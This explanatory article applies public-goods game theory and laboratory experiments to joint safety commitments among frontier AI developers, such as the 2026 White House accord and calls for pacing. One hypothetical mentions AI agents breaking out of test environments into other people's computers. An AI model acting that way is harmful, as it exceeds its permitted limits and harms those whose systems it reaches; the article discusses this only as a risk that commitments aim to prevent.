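# All-or-nothing safety commitments among AI developers: does one non-adopter void the benefit for everyone?

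## Public goods, thresholds and joint safety commitments

A joint safety commitment is a promise that several artificial intelligence (AI) companies make together about how they will build, test or release their most capable systems. The companies are commercial rivals, and the safety they hope to produce reaches everyone, including companies that promise nothing. Economists have studied such benefits for decades. Some grow a little with each person who helps, while others appear only if everyone helps, so any one person can deny the benefit to all. If AI safety commitments are all-or-nothing in this way, one company outside the agreement makes the others' efforts pointless. If they are not, the others may do well to go ahead without that company.

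### Public goods and free riding

A public good is a benefit that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped to provide it, such as street lighting or national defence. In *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, the political theorist Taylor says the most persuasive justification of the state is the argument that people would fail to supply such goods without one. The difficulty is free riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it, as when a household that pays nothing towards street lamps still benefits from their light.

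How much people can free ride depends on how their contributions combine. For example, four farmers might own neighbouring stretches of a low coast and share three tasks. Helping with any one task costs a farmer 1, and full success is worth 2 to each farmer.

The four farmers can pay into a drainage fund. The fund is an ordinary public good because each payment drains a little more land and is worth 0.5 to every farmer, whether or not that farmer paid.

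They can also go out on a stormy night to close a heavy sluice gate. Closing it takes three people, and a fourth makes no difference.

Finally, they can maintain the sea dyke, each looking after the stretch in front of their own land. If one person neglects their stretch, the sea floods everyone. Coastal villages once had this duty, and *Experimental investigations of binary threshold public good games* (Spiller and Bolle, 2017) uses their dykes as an example of a good that needs every contributor. Another of its examples is a secret cartel, which any one member can expose.

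The table gives one farmer's payoff, meaning benefit less cost, for each number of neighbours who help.

| Task | This farmer's choice | No neighbour helps | One helps | Two help | All three help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drainage fund (ordinary public good) | Help | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| | Stay out | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Sluice gate (needs 3 of 4) | Help | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
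| Sea dyke (needs all 4) | Help | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| | Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In all three tasks, the farmers end up with 1 each if everybody helps and nothing if nobody does. The tasks differ in the incentive to stay out. A farmer who pays into the drainage fund gives up 1 and gets 0.5 back, so staying out is better by 0.5 in every column. Game theorists describe the likely result as a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only their own. The drainage fund has one such equilibrium, in which nobody pays.

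The sluice gate is a threshold public good, which is provided only if contributions reach a set level. Here, at least k of n participants must contribute, with k = 3 and n = 4. A farmer's best choice now depends on what the neighbours do. If exactly two of them are at the gate, the farmer is pivotal, meaning that their choice decides whether the gate closes, and they do better by going. If all three are there, the farmer does better by staying in bed, which yields 2 instead of 1. Free riding is therefore still possible, but only for a farmer whose help isn't needed. The stable outcomes are those in which exactly three farmers turn up, or none.

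With the dyke, k equals n, so every farmer's help is needed, and a farmer who leaves the work to the others floods their own fields along with everyone else's. Once the other three have done their part, a farmer gets 1 by helping and 0 by staying out. Any one farmer can therefore prevent the good from being provided, an arrangement called a veto structure here. Game theorists call the situation an assurance game or stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who catch the stag only if each of them keeps to his post. Every player wants to cooperate if the others do, and not otherwise. Neglect by everyone is also an equilibrium, so the dyke may still go unmaintained.

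The costs and benefits in the dyke row match a two-person example from a textbook by Hirshleifer and Hirshleifer. Brooks reprints and then criticises that example in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*.

### When the weakest contributor sets the level

Dykes vary in height, and most safety measures also vary in degree. For such goods, economists use a close relative of the veto structure called a weakest-link good, whose level equals the lowest contribution that any member makes. Jack Hirshleifer introduced the idea in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), writing that each individual in such a case "has a veto on the total". His example was a low island where every resident builds a section of sea wall and the lowest section determines when the whole island floods. This veto is weaker than the farmers' veto, because a member who does half the job leaves the group with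 half the protection, and only a member who does nothing reduces it to zero. When people can choose only between helping and not helping, a weakest-link good is the same as a good that needs all n members to contribute.

A generous neighbour can pay a miser's share into the drainage fund, but nobody can make up for a gap in the dyke by raising their own stretch. The article *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, which covers both kinds of public good, describes contributions in the weakest-link case as complements rather than substitutes.

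Brooks pointed out that, in the island story, a worried resident can build a wall around their own land, including the inland side. In Brooks's example, two owners each hold half of a square island. An owner's share of the common sea wall equals two sides of the island, while a wall around their own half equals three. Building alone therefore costs half as much again for a wall of the same height, but it keeps the owner dry whatever the neighbour does. Cooperation is still the cheaper way to protect both halves, since a common wall needs four lengths and separate walls need five, but one owner's refusal need not leave the other unprotected. Other goods that seem to need everyone may do so only because nobody has yet looked for a private substitute. Whether one exists is an empirical question about the hazard.

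### Joint commitments among frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company whose AI models are at or near the most capable in existence. Almost every account of this small group includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, usually alongside Elon Musk's AI company, which has traded as xAI and SpaceXAI. Developers that take on a joint commitment and keep it are adopters, and the rest are non-adopters. The public good is a lower risk of serious harm from advanced AI, whether people misuse a model or a model acts in ways its makers did not intend. A non-adopter's staff and customers also benefit from this lower risk, so a developer could free ride on the others' commitments.

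The commitments under discussion by late 2026 fall into three kinds, which may not all combine contributions in the same way.

**Promises to apply safeguards.** Each company promises to apply certain safeguards to its own models. The leading example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document that President Donald Trump and the heads or senior officers of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's company and the chip maker Nvidia signed in September 2026. It calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In early December the companies agreed to dates for the first steps, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for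 external auditor*.

**Promises to slow down or pause.** Companies could promise to pace AI development, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, or to pause that growth for a time. So far there have been more calls for such promises than promises. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that two months later, leading figures at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company endorsed a slower pace within a single day. They had not yet agreed on what "slow" would mean.

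In a shared testing regime, developers submit their models to a common examiner, ideally before release. The consultancy EY reports that in May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, made voluntary agreements with several leading developers for early access to their models. The White House followed in August with a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

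A company can also make a safety promise alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that his company was "unilaterally committing" to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, with offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A developer that acts this way evidently expects to benefit from its own precautions whatever its rivals do. Slowing down is the measure companies most often say they cannot take alone.

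Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes that reluctance as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, as with the drainage fund, each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the others choose, although all of them would be better off if all cooperated. The article's evidence is that a lab would lose out by slowing down alone, but a lone contributor also loses out in the sluice gate and dyke rows of the table, so this doesn't show which game the labs are in. The last column is more informative. If every other developer had verifiably slowed down and the remaining company would then prefer to slow down too, the game is an assurance game, and the companies lack confidence in one another. If it would rather race ahead, the game is not an assurance game, but it may not be a prisoner's dilemma either, since a farmer also stays in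 bed when three neighbours are already at the sluice gate. It is a prisoner's dilemma only if the company would race ahead however many of the others had slowed down.

### A veto by rule and a veto by fact

The claim that one non-adopter voids a commitment for everyone can mean two things. It can mean that the agreement contains a lapse clause, a term that frees all adopters if a required developer stays out or breaks its word (a veto by rule). It can also mean that the protection would vanish with one developer outside, even if all the others fully kept their promises (a veto by fact).

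Economists draw a similar distinction between thresholds set by technology and thresholds set by organisers. Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2009), in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, observe that some goods have a minimum size for technological reasons, since half a bridge is of little use. A community library can open with any number of books, so it needs a minimum sum only if its organisers have announced that they will not build a smaller one.

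The wording of a safety commitment can give each developer a veto over its benefits even when the hazard itself does not. Suppose four developers of similar size, each about equally likely to cause such an accident, promise to stop their AI agents from breaking out of test environments and into other people's computers. If one stays out, roughly three quarters of the danger is still gone, because the other three companies' precautions work on their own machines regardless. But if the agreement includes a clause that it lapses unless all four join, one refusal releases every company, and the protection disappears entirely if they all then drop their precautions.

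Suppose three of four AI developers commit to having their models refuse to help anyone design a certain weapon, and the fourth declines to join. The agreement has no clause releasing the three if another developer stays out, so they go on refusing every request. But a determined customer needs only one willing supplier. If the fourth developer's model is as capable and as easy to obtain, the customer goes there, and most of the protection is lost even though the other three comply fully.

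The two vetoes call for different remedies. Companies that dislike a lapse clause can leave it out, but they may want one for the same reason the library's organisers set a minimum sum. Rauchdobler and colleagues explain that a threshold can make one person's contribution essential, and a person who knows the outcome depends on them may find it worthwhile to contribute. A lapse clause is meant to put each developer in that position. It also works as a kind of refund, because adopters who would otherwise be restraining themselves alone regain their freedom of action. The drawback is losing whatever partial protection the remaining adopters could have kept up.

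Rauchdobler and colleagues note that the device also depends on an institution that can credibly commit to withholding the good when contributions fall short. A charity can return donations, but it is harder to believe that three developers would switch off working precautions against accidents on their own premises because a fourth had refused to install any. When a developer gains overall from its own safeguards, rivals have little reason to believe a threat to drop them. A threat to end a slowdown is more believable, because the developers that slow down lose customers and technical lead every month it lasts.

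The wording of a commitment cannot prevent a non-adopter from voiding its benefit in practice. Whether that happens depends on how the harm comes about, how capable the non-adopter is, and whether the adopters can protect themselves in some other way. The loss can also be partial. Amodei's case for pacing contained no lapse clause, yet Berkowitz quotes him as accepting a limit that outsiders impose. American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because beyond that point the projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. By that reasoning, a non-adopter abroad limits how much the others can slow down but does not stop them from slowing down within that limit.

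## Why needing everyone removes free riding but can still fail

Amodei's argument about China describes a partial veto. A complete veto is simpler to analyse. If a single developer outside a commitment exposed everybody to the full danger, the developers would be in the position of the four farmers on the sea dyke, who had no reason to free ride. In theory, such a commitment could therefore last, even though any one developer could wreck it. It could still fail if the members doubted one another, or if one of them didn't think the benefit was worth what it would have to give up.

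### The k-of-n game

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, studied the general form of the sluice gate and dyke games, in which the group succeeds if at least k of n players contribute. Each contribution costs a fixed amount c, and success is worth a larger amount b to every player. In the basic version, contributors lose their money if the group falls short. The players all know b, c, k and n, and they decide at the same time.

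A contribution changes the outcome only if exactly k − 1 of the other players contribute. A player should therefore contribute if b, multiplied by the probability of being pivotal, is at least c. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, write out this probability for the case in which each of the others contributes independently with the same probability, called q here:

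(number of ways to choose k − 1 players from n − 1) × q^(k−1) × (1 − q)^(n−k)

If the good needs everyone, k equals n and the expression shrinks to q^(n−1), which is the probability that all the others contribute.

Confidence that the others will contribute weakens a player's incentive to contribute when the group can spare someone, but strengthens it when everyone is needed. Suppose four of five players are each 95% likely to contribute. If the good needs four contributors, the fifth player is pivotal only 17% of the time, because the others will probably manage without help. If it needs all five, the fifth player is pivotal 81% of the time. If the four are each 99% likely to contribute, the figures become 4% and 96%.

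When k = n and players do not randomise, the game has the same two equilibria as the dyke: everyone contributes, or nobody does. Lower thresholds produce more equilibria. Spiller and Bolle count seven in a four-player game where two contributors are enough and five where three are enough, because any pair or trio could be the one that contributes. The players then have to agree on who will not contribute, which is hard if they cannot talk.

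Bolle (2014), in *On a Class of Threshold Public Goods Games*, concludes from this difficulty that if every member gains from a project, the group may do better to require all of them to contribute, even when the project could go ahead with fewer. Bolle's example has six players, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2.8. The players have no way to settle who sits out, so in equilibrium they all contribute with the same probability.

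| Contributors the rule demands (of 6) | Probability that each player contributes | Probability that the project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |

The zeros in the middle arise because contributing is worthwhile only if a player is pivotal at least 36% of the time (1 divided by 2.8). With a threshold of three or four, that probability never exceeds 35%, whatever the others do. When all six must contribute, each player gains 1.8. The group contributes more than the project needs, but it would lose more from members trying to free ride.

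The bottom row depends on a choice of equilibrium, however, because under that rule it is also an equilibrium for all six players to refuse. Bolle picks the one in which everyone contributes because all six prefer it, but players don't always reach the outcome they all prefer.

### How much trust a contributor needs

Suppose the good is worth 10 to each player and a contribution costs 3. If everyone contributes, each player gains 7. A player who contributes while somebody else stays out loses 3, and a player who stays out gets 0 whatever the others do. The expected payoff from contributing is therefore 10 × q^(n−1) − 3, which is positive only if q^(n−1) is above 0.3. The table gives the break-even value of q for this cost and two others.

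| Cost of contributing (benefit 10) | 2 players | 5 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

When contributing costs 3, it is worthwhile for a player only if there is at least a 30% chance that everyone else will contribute. With a single partner, it is therefore worthwhile even if that partner is more likely than not to stay out. In a group of five, which is about the number of leading American developers, each of the other four must be at least 74% likely to contribute. In a group of ten the figure rises to 87%, because there are more players who might stay out. Cutting the cost from 3 to 1 lowers the figure by 18 percentage points for five players but by only 10 for ten.

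These values are tipping points. If five players all put q at 0.80, each does best to contribute, so all do. If they all put it at 0.70, each stays out, which confirms their doubts. At 0.74 they are indifferent, and there is a third equilibrium in which each contributes with that probability. The project then succeeds only about 22% of the time, and Bolle shows that players in such an equilibrium gain no more on average than they would by refusing.

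Cooperation can fail even when nobody is selfish. All five players may want the good and know that the others want it too. A player can still stay out for fear that another will lose their nerve, and the other may be nervous for the same reason. Among AI developers, a chief executive's sincere public support for a joint commitment therefore doesn't guarantee that the company will keep it. Rivals also have to believe that the company trusts them to keep it too.

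Game theorists use two main criteria to predict which equilibrium players will choose. Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium that is better for everyone, which here is universal contribution. Risk dominance selects the one that is safer for players who are unsure what the others will do. Spiller and Bolle calculated that in their four-player games, risk dominance selected universal refusal when the good needed all four players. The two criteria therefore disagree when everyone must contribute, and it takes experiments to decide between them.

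The problem can disappear if the five players decide one after another, in public, and can't take a contribution back. Once four have contributed, the last player gains 7 by contributing too. The fourth player can foresee this and so also contributes, and by the same reasoning so do the first three. Mistrust is a threat mainly when players act simultaneously, in secret, or in ways they can later undo. Many AI safety commitments can be undone later. A company that signs a promise about how it will train next year's models hasn't yet contributed anything, and its rivals' signatures don't prove that they will.

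### What a refund changes

Mistrust matters only because a contributor loses something if another player stays out. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, studied a group that collects money for a street light and returns every contribution if the total falls short. In the example with a benefit of 10 and a cost of 3, a full refund changes only the player's payoff from contributing when someone else stays out, which rises from −3 to 0.

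| This player's choice | All the others contribute | At least one other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute, no refund | 7 | −3 |
| Contribute, full refund | 7 | 0 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

With the refund, contributing is better than staying out if all the others contribute, and no worse if they don't. Game theorists call this weak dominance. The player no longer has to estimate q, because contributing is the better choice whenever q is above zero.

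Failure is still technically possible. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that, as long as players don't randomise, every equilibrium of the game without a refund is also an equilibrium of the game with one, and the refund can add more. With five players who must all contribute, the number rises from 2 to 27. Everybody contributes in one of these, and the other 26 are all the combinations in which two or more players stay out. Those combinations are equilibria because no single player can rescue the project by joining, and those who did contribute lose nothing. But the players who stay out can never gain by it and might lose 7. This makes these failures much less convincing than the single failure in the game without a refund, where refusing is a sensible precaution.

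Bagnoli and Lipman let people give any amount they like. Suppose a street light costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two neighbours. If both offer nothing, neither can do better alone, because one neighbour would have to pay the full 1 for a benefit of 0.6. But offering 0.6 or more can't leave a neighbour better off, so each can expect the other to offer less than 0.6. An offer of 0.4 or less will then never complete the sum. A larger offer costs nothing if it fails, so both offer more than 0.4. Either of them could then close any remaining gap and still pay less than 0.6, so failure is no longer an equilibrium. Bagnoli and Lipman proved that if everyone avoids pointless offers of this kind, a group of any size buys the light whenever its members together value it at more than it costs.

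The method has worked at least once in practice. Bagnoli, Ben-David and McKee (1992) recount in *Voluntary provision of public goods* that in 1985 the New Democratic Party in the Canadian province of Manitoba asked its larger donors to fund an election campaign. The party promised to return all the money if contributions fell short of $250,000, and the donors gave $251,300. This is a single anecdote, and the members of a veto structure cannot make up for one another's absence as these donors could.

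Bagnoli and Lipman's result also depends on the light being all or nothing, and they show how it can fail when a group can buy one light or two. Suppose two people each value the first light at 1 and the second at 0.7. One light costs 1 and two cost 2.3, so the pair should buy both. But to raise 2.3, one of them must give more than 1. If that person gives 1 less, the group still buys the first light, and the person saves 1 but loses a light worth only 0.7 to them. The incentive to contribute is strong only when a small cut in one contribution causes a large loss. If developers' joint protection declined gradually as one of them cut corners, that developer could gain in the same way.

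Uncertainty about the threshold can have a similar effect. According to *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, if contributors don't know what the good will cost when they make their offers, they often provide too little of it in every equilibrium. For some patterns of uncertainty, this happens no matter how small the uncertainty is. Developers can't say precisely how much restraint would prevent a catastrophe, so a lapse clause that releases them from their commitments would not by itself guarantee that they offer enough.

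Refunds are also harder to arrange when people contribute something other than money. Bolle notes that in a climate treaty, a refund means that countries have no obligations if too few join, but a country that has already invested in cutting emissions can't get the investment back. A lapse clause in an agreement to pause AI development would have the same limitation, because a developer could restart its training runs but not recover the lost months. A partial refund still helps. If contributors in the example get back 2 of the 3 they paid, they risk losing 1 to gain 7, so they need only a one-in-eight chance that everyone else contributes. The break-even value of q falls from 0.74 to 0.59 in a group of five and from 0.87 to 0.79 in a group of ten.

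### A member who does not want the good

A refund protects players who want the good if others fail to contribute, but it doesn't sway a player who values the good at less than the contribution. Suppose that one player in the example values the good at 2 instead of 10, while the contribution is still 3. If everyone else contributes, this player loses 1 by joining them and nothing by refusing. It is rational to refuse, and under a veto structure that leaves the whole group with nothing. Such a player isn't free riding, because there is nothing to enjoy for free, and more trust wouldn't change the decision. A developer might be in this position because it thinks the danger is small, finds the safeguards unusually expensive, or gains so much from its rivals' restraint that joining them isn't worth it.

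Even a small chance that any one member doesn't want the good at the going price adds up across a group. If each member independently has a 90% chance of wanting it, all members want it 59% of the time in a group of five and 35% of the time in a group of ten. For a 90% chance of unanimity, each member would have to be 98% likely to want the good in the group of five and 99% likely in the group of ten.

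Doubts of this kind can also deter players who want the good. Suppose the group has ten members, a willing member values the good at 10, and a contribution costs 4 with no refund. Even if every willing member is certain to contribute, the chance that the other nine are all willing is only 39%. Contributing then has an expected benefit of 3.9 and a cost of 4, so willing members stay out, and the group goes without the good even when all ten want it. With a refund, willing members can contribute without risk and the group succeeds whenever nobody objects, but the refund can't raise the 35% chance of that happening.

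These figures assume that the players' wishes are independent. That is probably too pessimistic for AI developers, who read the same research and would hear of the same accidents. If they always reached the same view, the chance that all ten wanted a commitment would be 90%, the same as for a single developer.

### Unanimity when each member's valuation is private

A lone objector need not block an agreement if the others gain enough to compensate it. Economists associate this idea with the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can bargain freely will reach the efficient outcome. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied a group that can accept a proposal only if every member agrees. Only the members themselves know what the proposal is worth to them, and these values can be positive or negative and are independent of each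 other. Mailath and Postlewaite proved that, as the group grows, the probability that it accepts a worthwhile proposal falls to zero. They also constructed an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that agreement would be efficient.

*The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) explains why a proposal that needs everyone's agreement can still fail. Members who gain have a reason to understate their gains so that they pay less, and members who lose have a reason to exaggerate their losses so that they receive more. Only the risk that a lie will defeat the proposal keeps them honest, and in a large group one person's report rarely changes the outcome.

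Suppose, as an illustration, that each member has a 90% chance of gaining 7 from a proposal and a 10% chance of losing 3. The group goes ahead if the reported gains exceed the reported losses, and those who report a gain share the cost of compensating those who report a loss. A member who stands to gain 7 can pretend to lose 3 and collect 3 instead of paying. The risk that this lie defeats the proposal falls quickly as the group grows, from 10% in a group of two to about 0.4% in a group of five and about six in 100,000 in a group of ten. But if everyone reasons like this, all the reports are negative and the proposal fails. To make honesty worthwhile, the group would have to pay honest members as much as liars, and it has no money to pay every member at once.

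Other compensation rules have the same problem. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) lists three conditions under which Mailath and Postlewaite's result holds for every possible rule. Reporting truthfully must be in each member's interest, given what they believe about the others. No member may expect to end up worse off than without the deal, which gives each member a veto. Payments must balance within the group, with no outside funds. The result also depends on the cost of the good per head and on how the valuations vary. For instance, if nobody could lose from a proposal, nobody would object and need compensation.

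Lehrer and Neeman's real-world example is American oil. Several owners often hold rights to the same field, which is generally more efficient to run as a single unit. Although this was widely agreed, up to 60% of the oil fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were still not fully unified in 1975, more than a century after petroleum was first discovered in the United States. The delay fits the theory, although other obstacles may have contributed.

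Mailath and Postlewaite's result describes what happens as a group grows indefinitely, whereas there are only five frontier developers. In Lehrer and Neeman's example, the upper limit on the chance of agreement is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so quadrupling the group halves the limit. These results give no reason to think that five companies can't agree, but they suggest that a unanimity rule becomes more fragile with each smaller or foreign developer that also has to sign.

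Shared information weakens the result further. Lehrer and Neeman allow members' valuations to resemble those of their neighbours, as long as one member's valuation reveals almost nothing about the group as a whole. They then describe a case that breaks this assumption, where either everyone gains from the proposal or everyone loses. Fining all the members whenever their reports conflict is enough to keep them honest, and the group agrees whenever it should. Frontier developers fall between these cases, because evidence about the dangers of a new model affects all of them, but each company knows best what a delay would cost its own business.

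In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) studied groups that need some fraction of their members to take part at a cost, when members have private information. In very large groups, success becomes either almost certain or almost impossible, depending on how fast the required fraction falls as the group grows, and under a unanimity rule it stays at 100%.

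## What experiments find when every member must contribute

In theory, a group that needs every member to contribute can succeed completely or fail completely, and equilibrium analysis alone can't predict which. Economists have therefore run such games in laboratories, mostly with students playing for small sums of money. Some groups succeed nine times out of ten and others almost never do, depending mainly on the rules of the game.

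### Agreeing on who pays what

Alberti and Cartwright (2016), in *Full Agreement and the Provision of Threshold Public Goods*, asked groups of five students to fund a threshold public good. In the basic version, each member started a round with 55 tokens. If the group raised at least 125, every member received 50, and if it raised less, everyone got their contribution back. With an equal split, each member would contribute 25 and make a net gain of 25.

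Groups often fail when every member must contribute. According to Alberti and Cartwright, success rates in such games are typically 40 to 60%, even among experienced players. The cost can be divided in 4,052,751 ways that are Nash equilibria, and every member would prefer one in which they pay less than 25. In an earlier experiment by Croson and Marks, groups succeeded no more than 60% of the time even when the experimenters recommended the equal split.

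Alberti and Cartwright tested unanimity by having every member of a five-person group list what each of the five should pay. In some groups, only the amount each member listed for themselves counted. In others, the group received the good only if all five lists were identical. Participants played ten rounds with equal endowments, then ten with unequal endowments and ten with very unequal endowments, forming new groups each time the endowments changed. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which groups obtained the good.

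| Tokens held by the five members | Own payment counts, rounds 1–5 | Own payment counts, rounds 6–10 | Lists must match, rounds 1–5 | Lists must match, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 each | 73 | 53 | 17 | 53 |
| 45 for three, 70 for two | 50 | 53 | 22 | 67 |
| 25 for three, 100 for two | 33 | 28 | 37 | 73 |

Groups that had to agree nearly always failed in their first round together. Over all 30 rounds, they obtained the good slightly less often than groups that did not have to agree (45% against 49%). They had a clear advantage only in the later rounds of the second and third parts. The advantage was smaller in another version of the experiment, where members knew the range of endowments but not who held which. In the last five rounds of that version, groups that had to agree succeeded 87% of the time and the others 80%.

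Groups without the agreement rule failed because they raised too little money. When groups with the rule failed, they had usually offered more than enough, but their lists didn't match. Once the lists matched, they tended to keep matching. About half of the groups with the rule obtained the good in every round after their first success, compared with 6 of 51 groups without it.

Alberti and Cartwright attribute this stability partly to pivotality. When only the total matters, a member who expects the others to give 110 can cut their payment to 15 and still get the good. If two members try this in the same round, the group falls short. When full agreement is required, any such cut blocks the deal, so every member is always pivotal. Members also needn't worry that others will exploit their generosity, because nobody pays unless everyone has accepted the same division.

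Being pivotal helps little if members don't know what to agree on. The equal split is the obvious choice because it doesn't single anyone out. Suppose one member pays 5, hoping the others will pay 30 each. The other four might all be willing to give somebody a discount, but without communication each would have to guess which of four members should get it. The chance that all four pick this member is 1 in 256. The member would give up a likely gain of 25 for a tiny chance of gaining 45.

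The equal split remained popular even when it was plainly unfair. In the third part, it required the three poorer members to contribute every token they had, while the two richer ones kept 75. Yet all but one of the groups succeeding by the final round had settled on it.

### Why large groups fall to the lowest effort

Much larger groups did badly in the minimum-effort game, a laboratory version of a weakest-link good. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had 14 to 16 people each choose an effort level from 1 to 7. A player's payoff was:

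0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

If everyone chose 7, each player earned 1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 0.70. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only 0.10.

*When and Why*, a survey of such experiments (Devetag and Ortmann 2006), reports that over ten rounds, choices fell quickly to 1 and stayed there. In some sessions, the experimenters then removed the cost of choosing an effort above the group's minimum. Players soon moved up to the best outcome, but their choices collapsed again when the cost returned for five more rounds. Other researchers have seen the same decline in groups as small as six.

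As in the game with a fixed contribution, players in a larger group need more trust in one another. Suppose the others will choose either 7 or 1. With one partner, a player does better choosing 7 than 1 only if the partner is at least 50% likely to choose 7, whereas with 14 others, each must be at least 95% likely to do so. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, likewise argues that the results appear to come from strategic uncertainty, or players' doubts about what others will do.

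Pairs did much better, but only when the same two people played together repeatedly. Devetag and Ortmann report that these pairs reached the best outcome, while people who met a new partner each round did not. Di Girolamo (2015) found that groups of three coordinated more easily than groups of six over ten rounds.

The minimum-effort game differs from Alberti and Cartwright's game in several ways besides group size. Alberti and Cartwright's players got their money back after a failure, whereas effort above the group's minimum is wasted. They also saw all five lists, so they could tell who disagreed and over what. Players in the minimum-effort game learned only their own payoffs, which revealed the lowest choice but not who had made it. Effort also comes in degrees. If a nervous player drops from 7 to 5, the others then do best by dropping to 5 too, so repetition can lower the group's effort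 step by step. An agreement that succeeds only when all the lists match has no lower level of success to settle for. An obvious target can't explain the difference in results, because 7 was as obvious as an equal split.

The two experiments differed in several ways, so comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered. Later studies changed the minimum-effort game in smaller steps. In Devetag and Ortmann's survey, groups coordinated better when the best outcome paid more or when effort cost less. They also did better with more rounds, which made it cheaper to try a higher effort and see whether others followed. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception rather than the rule, in and outside the laboratory. Their evidence supports that view mainly where people can talk, keep the same partners or test one another's intentions without risking much.

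### Four strangers and four thresholds

Bolle and Spiller (2016), in *Not efficient but payoff dominant*, studied a case between these extremes. Their groups had only four members, and each member chose whether to contribute, but nobody got a refund. Contributing cost each player 40% of what success was worth to them, which was 4 out of 10 for half of the players and 8 out of 20 for the rest. Participants played eight rounds at each threshold, from one contributor to all four, with a new mix of partners every round.

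The table gives the average share of players who contributed. The last column is calculated from that share, assuming the four players decide independently.

| Contributors needed (of 4) | Players who contributed | Implied group success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 83% |
| 2 | 53% | 72% |
| 3 | 62% | 51% |
| 4 | 78% | 36% |

People contributed most when the group needed every member to contribute. But contributions rose more slowly than the number required, so groups would have succeeded least often when everyone was needed.

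Experience changed this ranking. Participants who faced the four-contributor rule in the first half of their session contributed 63% of the time. The break-even rate for these payoffs was 74%, so on average they lost money by contributing. Those who faced the rule in the second half, after at least 16 rounds at other thresholds, contributed about 90% of the time, a rate at which two groups in three would succeed. When the group needed three contributors, the second-half rate was still only 63%, enough for about half of the groups to succeed. Experienced players therefore did better when they needed everyone than when they could spare one person, which fits Bolle's argument that groups sometimes benefit from requiring all their members to contribute.

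Bolle and Spiller also found that players whose choice had been decisive in one round had about 2.4 times the odds of contributing in the next, even though their partners had changed. Their results contradict risk dominance, which predicts that everyone will refuse in this game. The minimum-effort results suggest that this willingness to contribute doesn't extend to large groups. Bolle and Spiller mention an experiment by Feltovich and colleagues in which 37 to 45% of players contributed without communication, whether the group had two members or seven. At a rate of 40%, a pair would succeed 16% of the time and a group of seven less than 0.2% of the time.

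In another version of the game, players had to hold back rather than contribute. Each could take a payment of 4 or 8, but if any of the four did, everyone lost 10 or 20. A promise among developers to avoid a dangerous step resembles this version more than it resembles pooling money. In the second half of the sessions, players took the payment only 6% of the time. If their choices were independent, all four would have held back in 78% of rounds.

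### When nobody knows how much is enough

*One bad apple spoils the barrel?* tested what happens when players don't know exactly what success requires, unlike in the games described so far. Each of the ten players in a group had 20 tokens. The first ten tokens a player contributed cost €0.10 each, and the next ten cost €0.50 each. Every token contributed earned €0.05 for each member of the group. If the group missed a threshold, each member also lost €15.

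In the weakest-link version, the smallest contribution had to reach the threshold, whereas in the summed version the total had to reach it, so larger contributions could make up for smaller ones. Some groups knew the threshold was 15 tokens each, or 150 in total. Others knew only that the computer would draw it at random from a narrow or a wide range, with every level equally likely. Before choosing, all the players made non-binding pledges and saw one another's. The table shows the average probability that a group's contributions would be enough.

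| What players knew about the threshold | Weakest link | Summed contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact level (15 each, or 150 in total) | 90% | 60% |
| Narrow range (14–16, or 140–160) | 46% | 74% |
| Wide range (10–20, or 100–200) | 15% | 50% |

When the threshold was known, groups that needed everyone to contribute did better than groups that could spare someone. In the weakest-link version, 99% of players gave at least 15 tokens, and nobody gave fewer than 10. When the threshold was uncertain, the groups that needed everyone did worse. The differences within the summed column could be due to chance, but those within the weakest-link column are too large to be plausibly due to chance.

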